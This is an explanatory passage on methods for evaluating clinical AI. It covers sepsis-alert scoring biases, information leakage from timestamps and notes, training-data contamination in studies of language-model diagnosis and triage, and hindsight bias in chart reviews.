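If this inference is right, 0.47 understates how well the model ranked patients over equal periods. At the earliest cutoff, the model flagged about a fifth of both groups, but the septic patients typically reached that share within a few hours, while the controls had several days to reach it. The size of the bias is unknown, but it would be small if most of the controls' alerts also came soon after admission, a pattern Wong and colleagues saw with version 2.

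The bias is also a better explanation for why both early results are low than for the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Typical septic patients already had a short series when they met the criteria, so stopping at the first order changed the imbalance only a little. The sensitivity of 20% doesn't depend on the controls.

The imbalance reverses at discharge. Septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours, and 268 / (268 + 86) is 0.76, so an otherwise useless model could get a respectable AUROC from length of stay alone. This may explain some of the 0.87 AUROC at that cutoff.

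In Wong and colleagues' results for version 2, stopping at the first order lowered performance by at most 0.03, which suggests that a shorter series for septic patients need not do much harm. But their patients without sepsis had median stays of only 0.2 to 1.0 days, so the imbalance was probably much smaller than in the earlier Michigan study.

### Counting hours or counting patients

Do and colleagues prefer hourly scoring without matching. They argue that a test should include the easy hours before a patient goes home, because a live model runs from admission to discharge. Hourly scoring also gives the positive predictive value that matters to a nurse, the chance that sepsis will follow within six hours of an alarm.

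Counting alarms by the hour also shows how much work they create. At a threshold set for 80% sensitivity, the model raised 0.55 alarms per patient per hour among Berlin patients without sepsis. Muting each patient's alarms for four hours after every alert reduced this to 0.14, still more than three alarms per patient per day. Highest-score evaluation would count all of a patient's alarms as one false positive.

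Some alerts lead to only one action, which is the argument for counting each patient once. *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021) counted only the first alarm in each of 156,309 intensive care stays, so a patient without sepsis could produce at most one false alarm. At 80% sensitivity, 39% of the stays the model flagged involved sepsis (with the share of septic stays adjusted to 17%), and the alarm came a median of 3.7 hours before onset. The lead time is essential to interpreting this result because the study counted any alarm in a septic patient's stay as correct, even one raised days too early.

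Wong and colleagues report that with version 2, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one followed by sepsis at any point in the stay. The whole-stay figure is useful for a hospital that uses an alert to put a patient on a watch list. It would badly understate the work if a nurse had to go to the bedside for every alert.

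Hourly scoring also has weaknesses. With a six-hour horizon, an alarm seven hours before onset counts as false, although staff might find the extra hour useful. Do and colleagues acknowledge that patients may already be getting worse in some of the hours they treat as negative. Their weighting also gives an hour in a one-day stay five times the weight of an hour in a five-day stay. This prevents long stays from dominating the AUROC, but staff still have to answer every alarm, however long the patient's stay.

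*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* takes the highest score in each separate 12-hour block. A high score counts as correct in the block immediately before sepsis and as a false alarm in any other block. Longer stays contribute more blocks, but the model has the same amount of time to raise an alarm in each one. This seems a better default than taking the highest score of a whole stay, with the block length set by how long staff would act on an alert.

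Whichever method a tester uses, repeating the test with a horizon that is far too long is a useful check. Do and colleagues tried horizons of up to 100 hours. That far ahead, the records should contain little sign of approaching sepsis. The AUROC fell towards chance on the Berlin data but stayed higher on the US data. The researchers suggest the model may have learned general signs of poor health or habits specific to the Boston hospital.

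### Why a single score at triage avoids the problem

A triage score needs no end point for patients who stay well, because the model scores each patient once, when the nurse completes the form, before anyone knows who will have the outcome. Every patient has one chance to set off an alarm, so n / (n + m) is 1 / 2. The tester also has no reason to take a control's data from just before discharge. Sherman and colleagues recommend a reference point like this, which doesn't depend on the outcome, for any test of a predictive model.

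The problem with window length occurs again if the hospital recalculates the score whenever a nurse repeats the vital signs and the tester keeps the highest result. Patients who wait longest would then have the most chances to trigger a false alarm.

A good result at triage is also weak evidence that the same model will work later in the stay. Sherman and colleagues trained one model to predict death from data available 12 hours after admission and another on data from repeated points throughout the stay. When they tested both at regular intervals until the patients left or died, the first had an AUROC of 0.821 and the second had 0.882.

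## Language models given emergency records stage by stage

Most of the models described so far work from numbers and codes. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can also read nurses' and physicians' notes, so it can use facts that nobody entered in a structured field. Notes are harder than numbers to limit to what was known at a given stage, because one note may contain facts from several hours.

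### Why a note has no single time

In the earlier example, the patient's triage ended at 10:10. A physician opens a note at 10:25 and records two days of fever and back pain. The physician adds blood results when they arrive at 11:20, adds a kidney infection as the likely diagnosis after a scan at 13:00, and signs the note at 14:00. The database may stamp the whole document with either 10:25 or 14:00. If a tester simulates a prediction at 10:30 using the earlier stamp, the model receives a diagnosis that was added hours later. Using the later stamp withholds the whole note, including the history the physician had already typed by 10:30.

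A misdated note can leak more than a misdated number because it may state the diagnosis. Later edits to a note can also leak information, and they are harder to detect. For example, after a scan shows a kidney infection, the physician may change "back pain" to "pain over the left kidney". A search for mentions of later tests would miss this edit because the sentence still describes the patient's symptoms on arrival.

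The best source for a note, as for any edited entry, is the latest version saved by the prediction time. If no versions were saved, a tester can limit the input to notes that staff signed before that time. This discards useful text, but it tends to make the model look worse than it is, which is safer than making it look better. A tester can also choose notes by type, assuming that a triage note contains only what the triage nurse knew. Someone should then check that assumption by reading a sample of the notes and counting the references to later tests, treatments and decisions.

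### Seventy-six patients at three stages

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared two attending (senior) physicians with o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024 that works through a problem in steps before it answers. They ran the experiment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital that supplied MIMIC's records. They chose text by type from the records of 76 emergency patients. The model and the physicians read the same text at three stages and listed possible diagnoses each time.

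An earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, describes how the team assembled the text:

| Stage | Text supplied |
|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, chief complaint, presumptive diagnosis, triage nurse's note, urgency level, means of arrival, first vital signs |
| Emergency physician | History, examination, the physician's reasoning, laboratory results and imaging reports |
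| Admission | The admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan |

When a junior physician had written the notes, the text at the last two stages also included the attending physician's additions. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers did not clean up the records before giving them to the model.

The team collected the text for the second stage at the end of the emergency visit, which is later than the stage's name suggests. By then, the test results were back and a physician had written down what they probably meant. The result for this stage therefore applies to a second opinion given just before the patient leaves the department, not to one given when a physician first sees the patient.

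The 2024 version lists the presumptive diagnosis among the data that nurses recorded at triage. It is a fair input if a nurse did enter it then, but if staff could update the field during the visit, it may have contained a later and better diagnosis. The model and both physicians saw the same field, so a late entry would probably have raised all their scores, distorting the individual percentages more than the gap between them.

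The researchers randomly selected patients from a two-week period, but only those the hospital then admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. As in Luzhou, nobody could have identified this group at triage. The results don't cover people who went home, who make up most arrivals at many departments and often leave without a firm diagnosis.

### How the team set and graded the answers

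Two internists (specialists in adult medicine) on the research team determined the true diagnosis. Each read the patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and recorded a final diagnosis independently. They then settled their disagreements in person. Using the entire record is appropriate for a reference standard. According to the 2024 version, the internists did this before the model received any text, so its answers could not have influenced the diagnosis.

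The same two internists then graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the true diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). A list counted as correct if it scored 4 or 5. Only the first five diagnoses were considered, and their order did not matter.

Grading needs a different kind of blinding from those introduced earlier. Raters must read a list of diagnoses to grade it, so the researchers could hide only who or what had written it. Language models and physicians write differently, so the team used a program to extract the diagnoses from each answer. A second language model, running on the team's own computers, spelled out abbreviations such as "PE" (pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs), leaving each answer as a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found one that the process had garbled,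 which the team fixed by hand.

The raters were also asked to guess the source of each list. One chose "can't tell" for 94.4% of lists and guessed correctly for 3.1%, so this rater's few guesses were little better than chance. The other chose "can't tell" for 83.6% and guessed correctly for 15.2%, so about 93% of this rater's guesses were right. Brodeur and colleagues treat the 15.2% as a sign that blinding succeeded, but that figure counts every "can't tell" as a failure to identify the source.

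So one of the two raters could recognise the source of roughly one list in seven. Reformatting removes an author's style but not the content, so the choice of diagnoses, or a list shorter than five, may have revealed the author. If the recognised lists were spread evenly, there would be about 12 among the 76 from each participant at each stage, compared with o1's lead of 9 patients over the better physician at triage. The bias was probably far smaller than that comparison suggests, because the rater would have had to move many of those scores across the threshold, and the second rater also influenced the final grade. Repeating the analysis without the recognised lists would show how much the bias mattered.

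The raters gave the same score to only 54% of lists before they discussed their differences. Some disagreements were between two failing scores and could not affect the result. But what counts as "very close" to a diagnosis is a matter of judgement, and a rater who suspects where a list came from could score it generously or strictly.

### Results at triage, after the emergency visit and on admission

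The paper gives percentages without intervals, so the 95% intervals in brackets below were calculated from the underlying counts, such as 51 of 76 patients for o1 at triage.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (56–77%) | 55.3% (44–66%) | 50.0% (39–61%) |
| Emergency physician | 72.4% (61–81%) | 61.8% (51–72%) | 52.6% (42–63%) |
| Admission | 81.6% (71–89%) | 78.9% (69–87%) | 69.7% (59–79%) |

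The intervals overlap, but this does not rule out a real difference, because all three participants read about the same patients. The comparison depends on how often one participant was right about a patient whom the other got wrong. At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than Physician 1. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if o1 was right about 9 patients whom the physician got wrong and the reverse never happened, but it could easily explain a split of 20 to 11. Brodeur and colleagues tested the differences with a statistical model and found significant ones at the first two stages but not at admission.

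That test cannot make up for having only two physicians. The two differed by 5 to 9 percentage points at every stage. At the second stage they differed by 9.2 points, almost as much as o1's 10.5-point lead over the better of them. With a different pair, the lead could have been noticeably larger or smaller.

The model's lead over Physician 1 shrank from 9 patients at triage to 2 at admission. An eLetter to *Science*, reprinted in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, cites this as evidence that the model's advantage fades as information accumulates. Another explanation is that the admission text contained the admitting team's assessment, which usually names a likely diagnosis that any reader could copy. The internists who set the true diagnosis had also read that assessment, so part of the input was also part of the reference standard. This is called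 incorporation bias, and here it would push all three scores up and closer together.

Much less changed between the first two stages. Laboratory results, imaging and a physician's written reasoning raised the number of correct lists by 4 for o1, 5 for Physician 1 and 2 for Physician 2. These are surprisingly small gains for several hours of work. A good triage note may already point to the diagnosis in most admitted patients, but the gains would also be small if the presumptive diagnosis in the triage text came from later in the visit. Knowing when that field was filed would help to decide between these explanations.

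### Objections to the comparison with physicians

The two comparison physicians were internists. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects that emergency physicians have far more practice at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. She points out that the internists fell behind the model at the two stages where emergency staff usually take the lead, but kept up with it at admission, which is part of an internist's own work. NPR (2026) corrected a headline that had said AI outperformed emergency room doctors.

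Her objection rules out the headline, but it does not show that emergency physicians would have done better, since nobody tested them. Internists are also a reasonable comparison group for part of the task, because every patient went on to a medical ward or medical intensive care, where internists work. Adam Rodman, a senior author and one of the two raters, described a more modest aim when Narang (2026) interviewed him for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said the basic claim is that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data and is not an artefact of written test cases. Testing that claim requires a sensible human benchmark, but the models do not have to beat emergency physicians for it to be true.

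The physicians in the experiment also could not see or question the patient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only text, and that clinicians routinely use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient seems. Giving everyone the same text also hides how much the model's results depended on the staff's work. Panthagani notes that the emergency team had interviewed and examined the patients and chosen the tests before the model read anything. Rodman agrees, telling Narang that the models are good at combining information a physician has gathered but poor at many other parts of diagnosis.

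A tool that offers a second opinion would work from text that staff had already written, so the test is fairly realistic for that use. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication was failing. The model instead pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, and was right. Rodman told the reporter that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

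The most important objection for triage is that naming a diagnosis is a different task from deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Panthagani explains that an emergency physician's list deliberately favours conditions that could kill the patient, even when they are unlikely. For chest pain, a heart attack belongs on the list although heartburn is more common. With only five places, such a list will often omit the eventual diagnosis and score poorly, even though it serves the physician's purpose. She would rather know how often the model misses a deadly condition.

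Brodeur and colleagues largely concede this. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions often concern triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next. Another of their experiments came closer to the measure Panthagani wants. They gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, the triage information from 18 teaching cases and counted how many of the diagnoses a physician must not miss were on its list. The median share was 92%, not significantly higher than for attending physicians, junior physicians or the older GPT-4. This experiment did not show the clear lead found in the other comparison, though with 18 cases it could have missed a real difference.

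A model's diagnostic accuracy does not determine its sensitivity or specificity. In the invented cohort, suppose a hospital flags every patient for whom the model lists a life-threatening condition among its five diagnoses. It might flag 270 of the 300 ill patients, but also 5,000 of the 9,700 others. If the hospital counts only the first diagnosis on the same lists, it might flag 150 of the ill patients and 500 of the others.

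| Rule for raising an alarm | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five diagnoses is life-threatening | 90% | 48% | 5% |
| The first diagnosis is life-threatening | 50% | 95% | 23% |

Both rows use the same lists, so they would get the same Bond scores. The Boston experiment could not have produced a table like this because it included no patients who went home.

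Language models can also make mistakes about urgency that a diagnostic score would not show. In *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and experienced staff the same data on 100 consecutive emergency patients. The median Emergency Severity Index level was 2 from GPT-4 and 3 from the staff, so the model rated patients as more urgent. A department that followed its ratings would have given too many patients high priority.

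The eLetter adds a complaint about scoring, which is that the paper's methods reward long lists. In a set of 101 published cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first in 66.3% but had it somewhere in its top ten in 81.2%. The limit of five makes this less of a problem in the emergency experiment, though a physician who listed only two or three diagnoses would still have been at a disadvantage. (The eLetter is wrong to say that o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list for 67.1% of patients at triage, because that figure counts all five places.)

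### The San Francisco study of patient pairs

*Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (Williams, Zack and colleagues, 2024), a study from the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether GPT-4 could judge urgency. The researchers showed GPT-4 the written histories of two emergency patients and had it choose the one in more urgent need. A choice counted as correct if triage staff had given that patient the more urgent Emergency Severity Index level. The researchers drew 10,000 pairs from 251,401 visits between 2012 and 2023, with 1,000 pairs for each combination of two different levels.

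GPT-4 chose correctly in 89% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On a subset of 500 pairs, it scored 88% (95% interval 86% to 91%), and a junior physician who was also the paper's first author scored 86% (83% to 89%) after reading the same histories.

The 89% accuracy is inflated by the even mix of pairs. One pair in ten matched a level 1 patient with a level 5 patient, and GPT-4 almost never got these wrong. It was right 75% of the time when comparing levels 2 and 3, a distinction that many real decisions involve. When Williams and colleagues reweighted the pairs to match how often each combination occurs among actual visits, overall accuracy fell to 83%. They also left out pairs at the same level, so the test cannot show whether the model would help to sort patients within level 3. Nurses assigned that level to nearly half of all patients in the large American dataset described earlier.

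Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, criticise the study for using clinical notes "generated after the fact". The study's methods support their main point, since the histories came from emergency physicians' notes, while staff assigned the levels at triage, which normally happens before a physician sees the patient. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may contain information unavailable when staff assigned the level.

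The researchers reduced this problem by using the earliest physician note from each visit and extracting only the chief complaint, the history of the illness and the patient's answers to routine questions about symptoms. GPT-4 therefore did not receive the sections on test results, diagnosis or treatment. It also lacked vital signs, which triage staff had. "After the fact" is a fair description of the notes if it means after triage, but misleading if readers take it to mean after the outcome was known.

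If the timestamp records when the physician opened the note, the history in even the earliest note may include sentences written hours later. When two notes had the same timestamp, the researchers kept the longer one, which is more likely to be the fuller and later account.

The text can also reveal the correct triage level. A physician can usually see the level before meeting the patient, and a level 1 patient may be too ill to speak. A history that opens with a note that the patient could not answer questions almost reveals the level. This would help a model most on pairs that include a level 1 patient, which made up 40% of the balanced sample but are a much smaller share of real pairs.

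To address the delay, Williams and colleagues compared outcomes across triage levels and found that patients with more urgent levels were more likely to be admitted or to die within 30 days of admission. This supports using the triage level as a measure of how ill patients were, but it does not test whether the notes contained later information. Giving the model the triage nurse's own note for the same pairs and measuring how far accuracy falls would test this more directly.

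The model had a fuller history than the triage nurse but no vital signs, so the size and even the direction of the overall bias are uncertain. The comparison with the junior physician is more reliable because both read the same text. Williams and colleagues also had in mind a future use in which software takes the patient's history before any clinician is free. Their result is reasonable evidence that a language model can rank patients from a good history, but weaker evidence that it can do so from what a hospital has on file at the end of triage.

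Lee and colleagues tried that harder task. They gave language models only triage data from MIMIC (vital signs, pain score and chief complaint) and asked for the exact level from 1 to 5. On 1,000 patients, the answers matched the nurse's level 57% of the time with a plain prompt and 68% when the prompt included 40 similar past cases. These figures can't be compared with the 89%, because choosing among five levels is harder than choosing between two patients. Lee and colleagues point out that the nurses' levels may be wrong, so some of the disagreements may be the nurses' mistakes.

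### Test cases in the training data

The information cutoff controls what a model is given about a patient during the test. Language models need a second cutoff, because developers train them on collections of text that may include the test cases. If a hospital's case report is on the internet with its final diagnosis, a model trained on it may produce that diagnosis from the first paragraph alone. Removing every later result from the prompt will not prevent this. Testers therefore need cases that became public after the model's training data ends, or that were never public.

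Older kinds of risk score seldom have this problem, because their developers know which patients they used for training. An outside tester usually cannot find out what data a commercial language model was trained on. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London makes this complaint about o1 in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

o1-preview probably did not see the records of the 76 Boston patients in training, since the hospital cannot publish them for privacy reasons. The risk of prior exposure is greater in another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, which used 143 diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2021 and September 2024. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so the researchers compared its results on cases published before and after that date. It included the correct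 diagnosis in its answer for 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that this makes contamination unlikely but does not rule it out. There is reason for even more caution, because the percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones, which gives a 95% interval for the drop of about −10 to +23 percentage points. Memorised answers could have added 20 points to the earlier result without this test detecting it. The later cases may also have been easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

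Six further cases provide a different check because their owners have never released them, to stop anyone memorising the answers. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. After allowing for differences between cases, the model's lead was 20 points, with an interval from just below zero to 41. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain all of the model's success, but six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

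Lee and colleagues' results show that contamination can be hard to identify from scores alone. The same plain prompt matched 57% of the nurses' levels in hospital records and 79% of the answers to practice cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook. The handbook is public, so the model may have seen those cases in training. But the cases are also tidier and more fully described than real records, and they have agreed answers. Any of these differences could produce the 22-point gap.

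A training set can leak later knowledge even when it contains none of the test patients. Suppose a tester uses records from February 2020, and one patient has a fever, a cough and no sense of smell. A model trained on text up to 2023 will immediately suggest Covid-19, but the physicians on duty had little reason to connect the loss of smell with it. The model would appear to outperform them, although a model that existed in February 2020 could not have made the connection either. This problem can affect tests on long runs of old records, such as the UCSF visits, which span this period.

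Testing on patients who arrive after the model's training ends solves both problems, and Carneiro recommends a prospective study for this reason. Each new model must then be tested on new patients, because its training data will usually run to a later date. Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models had already replaced the one they tested by the time their paper appeared.

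## A replay of hospital admissions with and without later results

The Boston experiment gave the model and the physicians more text at each stage, but it did not measure the effect of later text leaking into an earlier stage. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* by running the same AI systems twice on each of 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a teaching hospital in China. In one run the systems received the evidence day by day, and in the other they had the whole record from the start. Having the later results hardly changed how often the systems reached an acceptable final diagnosis, but it made their decisions along the way look much worse.

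### Rebuilding an admission day by day

Much of each record was a free-text account of the stay that mixed test results with doctors' opinions and plans, and only some of these were dated. A language model split this account into single events. For each event, it copied the exact words from the record and gave the day the information became knowable. The researchers excluded 4 of the original 100 records because the extracted events covered less than 85% of the account.

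The record gave or clearly implied the day for 653 events. The model inferred the day for another 345, and one remained uncertain. Chen and colleagues released these 346 events on the latest plausible day. For example, if an undated scan result could have come back on day 2 or day 3, the systems received it on day 3. A dating error would therefore usually withhold information instead of leaking it.

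Each later day with new results had a checkpoint, set after that day's results came in and before the doctors acted on them. Treatments and procedures became visible at the first checkpoint after the day they took place. Including the one at admission, each stay had an average of 4.8 checkpoints. At every checkpoint, the system had to list possible diagnoses and recommend tests, treatments and a destination for the patient. At the last checkpoint, when it had all the evidence, it also gave a final diagnosis.

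The systems did not receive the clinicians' assessments, plans or discharge diagnoses, including any test results that doctors had written into their opinions. But in 79 of the 96 cases, the admission note contained the referring clinic's diagnosis. This is a fair input because the ward doctors also had it on day 1, but it gave the systems a strong hint.

A replay can't change the care a patient received. A system that asked for a test nobody had performed got no result, and it received the results of tests it had not requested. An ultrasound of the heart on day 2 therefore still shows that a doctor thought one was necessary, much as a blood culture order did in the Epic study. A daily cutoff would also be too coarse for triage, because it would not separate what staff knew at 10:10 from what they knew at 11:20.

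### The same systems on both versions of the record

In the full-record runs, the systems received all the objective evidence at every checkpoint, including a median of five items that did not exist yet. They did not see clinicians' opinions, and their instructions specified the point in the stay at which they were supposed to be deciding. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then rated each decision based on what was knowable at that point. It rated a decision unacceptable if any part was clinically unjustifiable on that evidence.

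Five systems produced 479 pairs of runs, where a run is one system's path through one admission. For the full-record runs, the last column gives the share of decisions before the final checkpoint that openly relied on later results.

| System | Acceptable final diagnosis: full record | Stepwise | At least one unacceptable decision: full record | Stepwise | Relied on later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
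| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 93.6% | 65.6% | 7.3% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.7% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 37.5% | 49.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.8% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.0% | 76.0% | 96.9% | 65.6% | 83.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 65.3% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 97.9% | 21.6% |
| All five | 77.8% | 77.4% | 88.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |

The difference in final diagnoses was 0.4 percentage points (95% interval −3.6 to 4.2). A small difference was likely because both runs contained the same evidence by the final checkpoint and differed only in the systems' earlier decisions. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether leakage helps a system reach a diagnosis early.

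The share of runs with an unacceptable decision was 33.4 percentage points (28.7 to 38.3) lower with stepwise release than with the full record. Both runs in a pair covered the same checkpoints, so the gap can't be due to one run having more chances to go wrong. Of the individual decisions, 58.1% were unacceptable with the full record and 30.3% with stepwise release.

Giving the systems the full record also hid most of the difference between them. GPT-5.6 Sol made an unacceptable decision in 7 of 96 admissions under stepwise release and in 63 with the full record. A hospital comparing it with Gemma would see a ninefold difference under stepwise release, but both would look poor with the full record.

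The figure for reliance on later results can be confirmed without clinical judgement. Chen and colleagues gave every piece of evidence a random four-character code and told the systems to cite the codes they used. In 52.8% of decisions, the system cited the code for evidence that did not exist yet. A language model that looked for such reliance found a similar rate, 51.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because a system can use a result without mentioning it.

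Dating errors do not seem to have distorted the stepwise results much. Of the 361 checkpoints before the final one, 201 had a boundary that depended on an inferred date. Excluding them raised the share of unacceptable decisions from 30.3% to 32.2%.

### When leakage helps a score and when it hurts

Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain, and an X-ray of the heart's arteries on day 3 shows a narrowed artery. A system with the full record diagnoses coronary disease on day 1 and recommends treatment for it. A test that compares this answer with the final diagnosis would mark it correct, even though the day-1 evidence may not have supported it. The system may also have skipped an urgent blood test because the record already included the X-ray result. Gemma's behaviour fitted this pattern. At admission, it ordered 0.67 fewer immediate tests and 0.53 more treatments per patient with the full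 record than with stepwise release.

Before the final checkpoint, the systems' working diagnosis matched the final one in 90.9% of decisions with the full record and 87.4% with stepwise release. But only 41.9% of those same full-record decisions were defensible on the evidence available at the time, compared with 69.7% of the stepwise ones. The full record improved diagnosis only slightly, partly because most admission notes already contained a referral diagnosis, which left little room for improvement.

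Chen and colleagues found that leakage also raised scores on ASCENT, a public set of teaching cases that are each revealed in stages. Adding each case's later findings raised the systems' average score for matching the expected diagnoses from 0.480 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1. These findings raise the score, and late diagnosis codes like those Ramadan and colleagues studied raise a model's AUROC, because the tests measure only whether the model was right in the end.

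In the invented cohort, the leaked blood results moved 30 ill patients into the flagged group and raised sensitivity from 60% to 70%. Suppose reviewers also checked each of the 1,000 flags against the patient's triage form, and that without the leak the form justified 900 of them. The 30 new flags depend on blood results from 11:20, so the form would not justify them. If they replaced 30 flags that the form did justify, the leak would lower the published share of justified flags from 90% to 87% while raising the published sensitivity.

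Much of the 33-point gap, however, comes from the reliance on later results, so it is not a measure of worse treatment. Qwen had no information about what each system had been shown, so it counted a mention of a day-3 result on day 1 as a claim without evidence. Such claims account for about 72% of the additional faults it recorded in the full-record runs.

The ratings for potential harm are closer to what would matter to a patient. Qwen rated a decision potentially unsafe if following it could plausibly cause moderate or severe harm. It gave this rating to about 67% of decisions with the full record and 55% with stepwise release. The share of runs with at least one such decision was 89.4% with the full record and 80.4% with stepwise release, a smaller gap because so many runs contained one either way.

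### What the reviewers knew

Clinicians later re-rated a sample of the stepwise runs using the same information as Qwen. They knew the patient's documented final diagnosis and had a physician-written guide to the risks and typical errors in that disease. They did not know which system had made the decision, what evidence arrived after the checkpoint or what the patient's own doctors did next.

This is an unusual mixture of knowledge and ignorance. Chen and colleagues reasoned that knowing the diagnosis helps reviewers to notice dangers that everyone overlooked at the time, but they acknowledged that it also invites hindsight bias. They therefore gave Qwen four rules:

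1. Judge each decision on the evidence available at its checkpoint.
2. Accept any alternative that is clinically defensible.
3. Do not penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
4. Rate potential harm as moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient. Disagreement about the diagnosis is not enough.

The rules describe the right standard, but psychologists have found that people struggle to follow such instructions. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some were first told that one of the endings had happened, which was often untrue. Students who were not told an ending gave a British victory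 a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Across all the accounts, being told an ending raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then told other students how the events had ended but asked them to answer as if they did not know. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know. This gap was smaller than the earlier one, but the difference could have been due to chance. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students told of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

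People may judge a decision by its outcome even when they believe they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants the results of medical decisions and gambles, then asked them to rate the quality of each decision. Those who felt that outcomes should not count still rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well.

The evidence on probability estimates is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. But chart reviewers usually have to judge whether care was good enough, and experiments on that kind of judgement have found much larger effects.

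### How a known outcome changes a chart review

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient. They wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When 112 anaesthesiologists rated the care, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was clear in 15 of the 21 pairs.

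A more recent experiment included reviewers who were told no outcome, so it can show where the distortion comes from. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent four written cases to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. For each case, doctors were randomly assigned to read about a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. In three of the four cases, the outcome changed the share of doctors who called the care adequate.

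| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome made good care look poor. The researchers had chosen the chest pain case as an example of poor care, but a good outcome led some doctors to excuse it. Hiding the outcome therefore protects against leniency as well as harshness. In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no difference.

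Other experiments found effects in the same direction. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners rated the same decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from St Emlyn's, describes a British survey of 93 clinicians, who rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if they died the next day. A headache case showed a similar effect but a chest pain case did not, and senior clinicians were as susceptible as junior ones.

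Suppose reviewers assess the triage of the 120 ill patients in the invented cohort whom the model did not flag. If the rates for the abdominal pain case applied to all of them, reviewers who knew of the bad outcomes would call the care inadequate for 67 patients, and reviewers who were told nothing about outcomes would do so for 19. If a study used these verdicts to compare nurses with a model, the nurses would look far worse when reviewers knew the outcomes, although the nurses' decisions were the same.

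These experiments used short written cases, and most told the reviewer about a severe outcome such as death or permanent injury. The reviewers in Chen and colleagues' study learned the diagnosis, which was long-standing coronary disease for half of the patients, so this knowledge may have influenced them less.

### Telling reviewers the diagnosis or hiding it

For ordinary case reviews, AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, recommends that reviewers not know the outcome when they classify diagnostic mistakes. It advises having an independent panel assess the process of care instead.

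But a reviewer who doesn't know how the case ended may miss an error for the same reason the original decision-maker did. If a system overlooks a subtle sign of a torn artery, the reviewer may overlook it too. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that reviewers judge whether an error occurred after more is known about the correct diagnosis, and that this knowledge exposes them to hindsight bias.

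Whether reviewers should see the true diagnosis depends on what they have to decide. They need it to judge whether the final diagnosis was right, and it helps them work out how a missed treatment could have hurt the patient. But when they judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, it can easily mislead them more than it helps. Chen and colleagues asked for both kinds of judgement in a single pass, so knowledge that helped with one could distort the other.

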